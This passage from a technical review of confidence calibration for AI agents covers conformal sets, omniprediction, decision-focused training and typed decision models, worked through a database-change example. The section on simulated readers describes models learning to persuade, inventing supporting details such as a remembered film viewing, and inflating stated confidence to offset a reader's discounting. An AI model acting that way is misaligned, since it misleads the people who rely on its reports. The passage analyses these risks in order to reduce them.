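| Confidence in words, such as "likely" | 39.4 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| CalibRAG | 42.7 | 0.06 | 0.77 |

On three sets of medical questions, CalibRAG's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.06, 0.23 and 0.24. These errors were lower than those of the alternatives, but the last two are too high for a threshold of 0.9. Jang and colleagues did not test the system on people.

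The forecast can also affect the event it predicts. In one example, the forecaster gave the best document a confidence of 21 percent, and the simulated user declined to answer because the confidence was so low. The grading prompt covers only whether the user gave the right answer, so a refusal would count as a failure and make the low forecast look accurate.

### Prediction sets and what people need

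A system can also convey uncertainty by giving the reader several possible answers instead of one answer with a probability. Conformal prediction produces sets of answers guaranteed to contain the true one at a chosen rate, such as 95 percent. The usual method takes separate calibration cases and scores how poorly each true answer fits the model's predictions, for example as 1 minus the probability the model gave it. With 99 calibration cases, the cutoff is the 95th smallest score. The set for a new case contains every answer that scores no higher than the cutoff. If the new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases, the score of its true answer is equally likely to have any of the 100 possible ranks, so the set contains that answer at least 95 percent of the time.

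*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that general-purpose guarantees like this can conflict with what decision-makers need. The 95 percent is an average over cases, and the rate can be much lower for some types of case. A set also doesn't show which of its members are more likely, so even a reader who wants only the highest average payoff has no single correct way to use it.

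Suppose the set for a migration contains "success" and "corrupted records" but not "clean rollback", and either kind of failure loses 9 points. An administrator who treats the two listed outcomes as equally likely expects to lose 4 points by running the migration, so she asks. A colleague knows that 90 percent of migrations succeed, 6 percent roll back and 4 percent corrupt records. If he gives the set a total probability of 0.95 and divides it between the two listed outcomes in proportion to those rates, he gets a 0.91 chance of success and runs the migration. A third reader, who prepares for the worst outcome in the set, asks whenever corruption is listed. Hullman and colleagues describe all three strategies. They cite a proof by Kiyani and others that preparing for the worst is the best use of a set for some risk-averse readers, but point out that not every reader has that goal.

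Their objection also applies to probabilities when the reader has information the model lacks, because a probability based only on the model's information is then wrong from her point of view. The most informative signal would combine her information with the model's, which is also the aim of human-aligned calibration. If she knows nothing extra, Hullman and colleagues expect automation to give the best decisions, although an organization may still want a person to decide for liability reasons.

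Hullman and colleagues still see possible uses for prediction sets. They cite an experiment in which people labeled images more accurately when they had to choose from the set. In another study, doctors described using sets to rule out dangerous conditions before choosing a treatment. Hullman and colleagues recommend studying such uses first and then choosing a guarantee to suit them. For instance, a developer could require a minimum payoff and then maximize coverage, instead of the reverse.

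### What a simulated reader teaches

Training on a simulated reader is inexpensive, but the model learns what influences that reader. If the reward depended only on whether the reader accepted an answer, the model would learn to persuade. Linguistic calibration and LACIE avoid this by also basing the reward on the correct answer, so persuading the reader of something false lowers the reward.

This safeguard covers only part of the message, because LACIE checks only the final answer, which is typically one to three words long. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that models often support their answers with invented details, such as a memory of seeing a film in the cinema. After training, the models used more detail and a more authoritative tone when they were right. An invented detail could therefore earn a right answer a better ranking by making the listener more likely to accept it. The models'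 truthfulness rose by 28 percentage points on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, so the tests don't suggest that they became less truthful overall. But a database administrator who relies on the stated reasons for a change would need a model trained with a reward that checks those reasons too.

A model can also learn to compensate for the simulated reader's mistakes. Suppose the simulated reader discounts stated confidence, so that it treats 0.95 as 0.85. The model then gets the highest reward by writing 0.95 for a change that has a 0.85 chance of being right. An administrator who takes that number at face value would run the change and lose half a point on average. A simulated reader can also be too trusting. Jang and colleagues prompted theirs to rely too heavily on the advice, as they believe people do. A forecaster trained on that user may underestimate how often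 a more skeptical reader would reach the right answer.

Using a stronger model as the reader may not solve this. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) reports that stronger assistant models are not necessarily better at simulating users, and argues for training separate models to do so. Its user models, trained on about 344,000 conversations, produce more varied behavior. The paper recommends simulation for finding flaws that affect many people, but says developers need to work with real experts or specific groups of users to learn about finer differences.

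The simulated readers also differ from the database administrator in the opening example, who is useful because of what she knows. LACIE tells its listener to ignore its own knowledge. A developer could combine the two lines of research by giving the simulated reader facts that the agent cannot see, such as which tables are busy, and rewarding the agent according to how well the resulting decision turns out. This would reward the agent for mentioning that its command locks the table, which may help the administrator more than a better confidence estimate.

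Training on a small simulated listener helped real listeners reject wrong answers, which is encouraging early evidence that such training transfers to people. But LACIE's participants answered trivia questions, and the players in the alignment experiment guessed card colors, whereas an administrator may review hundreds of changes by the same agent and gradually learn how far to trust its ratings. Retraining the agent could improve its messages but still worsen her decisions for a while, because she would still be reading its ratings the way she had learned to before.

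## One general confidence or one for each decision

A developer who has trained an agent's confidence for one decision may have to retrain the agent whenever the payoffs change. A general probability avoids this retraining, but it helps only if it is accurate enough near the new decision threshold.

### When the penalty falls from 9 to 1

Suppose the database team installs a backup that restores any table within seconds. A wrong change now loses 1 point instead of 9, and the threshold falls from 0.9 to 0.5. As in an earlier example, the agent's changes fall into three groups of equal size, with success probabilities of 0.3, 0.7 and 0.95. The table shows the average payoff per change for four agents.

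| Agent | Penalty 9 | Penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports 0.3, 0.7 and 0.95 | 0.167 | 0.433 |
| Reports 0.3 for the first group and 0.825 for the other two | 0 | 0.433 |
| Reports 0.3, 0.92 and 0.95 | −0.500 | 0.433 |
| Only runs or asks, trained with a penalty of 9 | 0.167 | 0.300 |

At a penalty of 9, the agent trained for the decision does as well as the perfect forecaster and better than the two flawed ones. After the penalty falls, it still asks about the middle group, although making those changes without asking would now earn 0.4 points each. It used to score 0.167 points per change more than the agent that reports 0.825, and it now scores 0.133 less. Without retraining, it is the better of the two only if at least 44 percent of the changes come before the new backup.

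An outdated decision rule does more harm when the penalty rises. An agent trained at a penalty of 1 runs both upper groups. If the penalty then rises to 9, the agent loses an average of half a point per change until someone notices.

A general probability can also serve two teams at once, one with the backup and one without, and anyone can check it against outcomes without knowing the payoffs. If an agent only runs changes or asks about them, and it keeps asking about good ones, its team cannot tell whether the agent expects them to fail or has learned too strict a threshold. The team would have the same problem with a confidence number trained with all the weight on one threshold.

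### Omniprediction

In theory, one predictor can do as well as many specialized ones. Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues showed this in *Omnipredictors* (2021). An omnipredictor is defined for a set of loss functions and a class C of competing rules. For each loss ℓ in the set, the user applies a fixed function k to the prediction f(x), chosen for that loss, and the result must satisfy

E[ℓ(k(f(x)), y)] ≤ E[ℓ(c(x), y)] + ε for every rule c in C.

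The developer trains f once, without knowing the loss. The competing rule can be the best one in C for that particular loss.

The main theorem is that, for yes-or-no events and convex losses that do not change too steeply, f is an omnipredictor if it is multicalibrated for C. Multicalibrated means that f is calibrated and that, among cases with the same prediction, the outcome does not correlate with the output of any rule in C.

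The proof is short if these conditions hold exactly. Among cases with the same prediction, a rule's output is uncorrelated with the outcome, so its average output is the same whether or not the event happens. With a convex loss, replacing the varying output with that average cannot increase the expected loss. So a single fixed action is at least as good as the rule in these cases, and the function k picks the best fixed action for the stated probability.

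In the earlier example of 100 changes rated 0.95, all 60 changes to ordinary tables are right, but only 35 of the 40 changes to payroll tables are. The rule "run it unless it affects payroll" correlates with success among these changes, so the predictor is not multicalibrated for a class that contains this rule. A multicalibrated predictor would have to rate the ordinary changes 1.0 and the payroll changes 0.875. The team would then run only the ordinary changes at a penalty of 9, but at a penalty of 1 it would run all 100 and earn 90 points.

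The guarantee depends on the class C. If C contains only simple rules about table names and command lengths, an omnipredictor might still score lower than a large language model trained for one penalty. Enlarging C makes the guarantee stronger, but finding the remaining correlations takes more data and computation. The guarantee also requires that the loss depend only on the action and the predicted event.

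An omnipredictor may also have to be more complex than any rule it competes with. An agent that can state only two confidence values cannot match both the rule that runs only the safest group and the rule that runs the upper two, because that takes three values. So the theorem doesn't remove the conflict between users when the model's capacity is the limit. Ordinary training on the Brier score also doesn't ensure that a model is multicalibrated for any useful class.

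### Decision-focused learning

Decision-focused learning trains a predictor to make its errors where they do little harm to the decision. *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"* (Elmachtoub and Grigas, 2022) defines the loss of a prediction as how much worse the resulting decision is than the best decision in hindsight. Suppose two delivery routes take 30 and 40 minutes. If the predictions are 10 and 15 minutes, the loss is zero even though both are far off, because the driver still picks the faster route. Predictions of 36 and 35 minutes are much closer to the truth, but they lead the driver to pick the slower route and lose 10 minutes.

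This loss is hard to train on because a small change in a prediction usually leaves the decision unchanged, so the training algorithm gets no signal about which way to adjust the prediction. Elmachtoub and Grigas replace the loss with a convex upper bound. Wilder, Dilkina and Tambe (2018), in *Melding the Data-Decisions Pipeline*, replace the discrete choice with a smooth approximation, so the algorithm can calculate how each prediction affects the final payoff. A developer could do the same for the database agent by making the probability of running a change rise gradually around a confidence of 0.9 during training.

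Training confidence for a specific decision helps most when the predictor cannot be accurate everywhere and the payoffs are known in advance. The two-value agent is one example. If the model can learn the true probabilities, training it for ordinary prediction leads to the same decisions and also lets it learn from cases far from the threshold.

*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) shows how a model's probabilities can change when training rewards only the decision. The study trained three Qwen3 models in two ways, using 500 examples for each task. Supervised training used cross-entropy, a proper scoring rule, on the probability of the correct option. Reinforcement learning used the usual reward for correctness, which is the payoff of a decision in which all errors are equally bad and abstaining is not an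 option. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter model.

| | Commonsense questions: accuracy (%) | ECE | Content moderation: accuracy (%) | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80.5 | 0.168 | 81.8 | 0.173 |
| Trained on the option's probability | 81.3 | 0.060 | 88.1 | 0.039 |
| Trained on the decision | 83.8 | 0.148 | 88.8 | 0.107 |

Training on the decision led to slightly better decisions of the kind it rewarded. But most of the model's probabilities stayed close to 1, so they would not much help a team that later wanted to act only when the probability was above 0.9. The accuracy gain may not come from the reward, because only the models trained by reinforcement learning could reason before answering. Yaldiz and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to the same difference. The reasoning has already determined the choice by the time the model writes it, so the probability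 of the chosen option carries little information. They report that a version of the reward that directly adjusts this probability lowered ECE by up to 0.09 at about the same accuracy.

### Task calibration

A developer can calibrate a model's confidence for the outcomes that matter in a task without fixing the payoffs in advance. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2026) call this task calibration in *Task-Aware Calibration*. A language model can express the same answer in many ways, so they first map each text to one of a few outcomes, such as a rating from 0 to 4, or a choice between calling a tool, asking for more information and abstaining. They sample 20 responses to each prompt and use the share of responses with each outcome as the model's probabilities. They then apply a correction, fitted on separate data, to make these probabilities match the observed frequencies. Software uses the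 payoffs only at the end, to pick the answer with the lowest expected loss.

If the correction is exact, the no-regrets guarantee described earlier applies to this choice. In tests on four models, choosing the best answer from uncorrected probabilities gave 51.1 percent accuracy on the tool-calling choice for Gemma 3 4B and 74.6 percent for Qwen3 30B. The correction raised these to 60.6 and 78.6 percent. On the hard factual questions of SimpleQA, the correction stopped three of the four models from losing points but could not supply missing knowledge, so they only reached a score of 0, which a model also gets by always abstaining.

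Tomov and colleagues also measured payoff loss over these outcomes, and it predicted how much each model would gain from correction, while ECE mostly did not. This is partly by definition, since payoff loss is the loss that an ideal correction would remove. In five tests with Qwen3 30B, correcting the whole distribution did about as well as the decision calibration algorithm, with differences no larger than the variation between test runs.

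For the database team, the outcomes might be success, a clean rollback and corrupted records. If corruption later becomes less harmful, the team can still use the same probabilities. But if it starts to care whether it can recover the corrupted records, it needs a new outcome and new data. Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that a single correction doesn't improve every task.

### Small decision models

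In September and October 2026, several developers released models built to supply probabilities to software. These typed decision models receive a description of a situation, a question and a list of permitted answers, and return a probability for each answer but no text. TypeSafe AI released the first, Jev, on 15 September. It answers multiple-choice, yes-or-no and scale questions. A user can ask Jev whether a command is safe, but sets the probability threshold for running it in separate software.

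These models therefore specialize in the listed options, not in the payoffs. TypeSafe AI has not published Jev's training reward. Two of the open models reviewed in *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) train on cross-entropy plus the Brier score, which are both proper scoring rules. The model in *SanSi* (Gan, Lee and Kang, 2026) trains on the same combination.

The next table gives calibration errors from three studies. They used different test questions, so the figures do not rank the models.

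| Model and test | Who measured it | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Jev, multiple choice | Independent researchers | 0.028 |
| Jev, single yes-or-no questions | Independent researchers | 0.052 |
| Jev, many yes-or-no labels at once | Independent researchers | 0.168 |
| SanSi, 1.4 billion parameters | Its developers | 0.093 |
| SanSi, 2.6 billion parameters | Its developers | 0.078 |
| StartLux-Decision, 4 billion parameters | Its developers | 0.081, or 0.032 after a correction |
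| StartLux-Decision, 27 billion parameters | Its developers | 0.028, or 0.020 after a correction |

The Jev figures come from Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*. The multiple-choice figure pools all the answers; the average over separate datasets was higher, at 0.061. They also recorded the probabilities that Qwen3.8-27B, a general open model, gave the options on the same requests. Jev, the specialized model, was more accurate on most datasets but no better calibrated on average, with a mean ECE over 33 datasets of 0.074, compared with 0.075 for Qwen.

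SanSi's developers trained several other models on the same data. The best calibrated of these was also the least accurate, with an ECE of 0.069 and 58 percent of answers right, compared with 72 percent for the smaller SanSi. The developers also found that calibration improved only up to the third pass through the layers. After that, the answers had mostly stopped changing but confidence kept rising.

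Another test of Jev seems to contradict the low error on multiple choice. *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it* (2026) compares Jev's answers with known target probabilities and finds that its multiple-choice answers were the worst calibrated of the three question types. Jev tended to give a very high probability to any option whose true probability was at least one half. This would add little error on a benchmark where most questions have a clear answer, which may explain the difference. A database team would do better to ask Jev "Is this change safe?" than to have it choose between "safe" and "unsafe", and should test the exact question in either case.

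Adjusting a threshold after training can be very effective. On UNFAIR-ToS, a set of contract clauses, Jev gave too much probability to rare kinds of unfair clause. Deußer and colleagues replaced the usual threshold of 0.5 with thresholds fitted on 1,000 examples. This raised the F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, from 0.50 to 0.75 without changing the model. On a set of German contract clauses, the score stayed at 0.20, because Jev's probabilities did not separate the legally void clauses from the valid ones well.

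*JEV versus LLMs* (2026) points out that a probability calibrated on one kind of text may also be wrong on another. Tang and Zheng describe a study of alignment failures, cases in which an AI system acted against its instructions or its users' interests. Jev's calibration error was 0.047 over all the cases, but the median error on individual benchmarks was 0.168. In another study, Jev's average confidence was 0.78 when it chose the wrong tool. Corrections fitted on a small sample did not transfer reliably even to new cases of the same kind of work.

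A general probability can need a new correction when software uses it differently, even if the payoffs stay the same. In *StartLux-Decision*, Zhuang, Su and colleagues (2026) found that when their 9-billion-parameter model was 80 to 90 percent confident in an answer, it was right 92 percent of the time. When software picked the highest-rated of 32 candidate answers, those in the same confidence range were right only 78 percent of the time, because choosing the maximum favors answers that the model has overrated. For a database team that gains 1 point for each correct change and loses 4 for each wrong one, running changes in this range would earn an average of 0.6 points each without the selection and lose 0.1 with it. Zhuang and colleagues report that correcting for the selection reduced the gaps between confidence and accuracy to at most 2.7 percentage points in 184 settings.

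In *Narrow Decision Models*, Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) propose training a model for one organization's decisions, such as which legal office should handle a court document. They train with proper scoring rules and let the organization set the thresholds. The model reads a description of each option, so a new organization chart does not require retraining. However, each field needs its own training process, and a general model remains better for other decisions. A first version agreed with the language model already in use on 91 percent of new documents, but this doesn't show that its answers were right or its probabilities calibrated.

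### Intermediate designs

A developer who expects high penalties but does not know them exactly can add training weight to a range of thresholds. Zhuang and colleagues do this with a reward that spreads half its weight evenly and puts the other half on a curve that peaks at a threshold of 0.875. Thresholds between 0.85 and 0.95 get about 21 percent of the total weight, instead of the 10 percent they would get from an even spread. This is just enough that the two-value agent would learn to keep the safest group separate. Its payoffs would then match those of the agent trained for a penalty of 9, including the lower payoff when the penalty falls to 1. A model with more capacity would not have to lose as much payoff.

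Zhuang and colleagues compared this reward with the Brier score on their 4-billion-parameter model, with the same limit on reasoning length. Calibration error was 0.063 with the extra weight and 0.070 with the Brier score, or 0.024 and 0.031 after a correction. Accuracy was almost identical, at 74.6 and 74.7 percent. On a separate benchmark of decisions that require calculation, the model got 52.9 percent of paired questions right with the extra weight and 53.8 percent with the Brier score. These differences are small and come from the developers' own tests, which measured general calibration instead of the payoff at a high threshold. The reward also trained only the model's reasoning, while a frozen copy supplied the probabilities, so training the probabilities directly might have had a larger effect.

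In another design, the agent reports a probability along with its recommended action. Before the penalty falls, the database agent would answer "ask, 0.7" for a change in the middle group. After it falls, the recommendation is out of date, but software can still use the 0.7. An administrator can also check whether the action follows from the probability.

The probability is useful for this only if the payoffs do not affect it. Yamin and colleagues found that fine-tuning reduced the shift in probability that payoffs caused for short answers from at least 0.16 to between 0.02 and 0.12. Describing the payoffs in new ways barely increased the shift, but it was two to three times as large in unfamiliar subject areas as in familiar ones. A shift of 0.05 is enough to move a change rated 0.92 below the threshold of 0.9, so a separate prompt without the payoffs is still safer for a team with a high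 penalty.

The model can also take the payoffs as input, as in RLEC, so the team only has to edit the prompt when the penalty falls. Yamin and colleagues trained their models on five pairs of costs. Two of these pairs set thresholds of 0.91 and 0.5, and moving from the first to the second is almost the same change as the database team's. None set a threshold above 0.91, so the results do not show whether such a model would become cautious enough if the penalty rose to 99.
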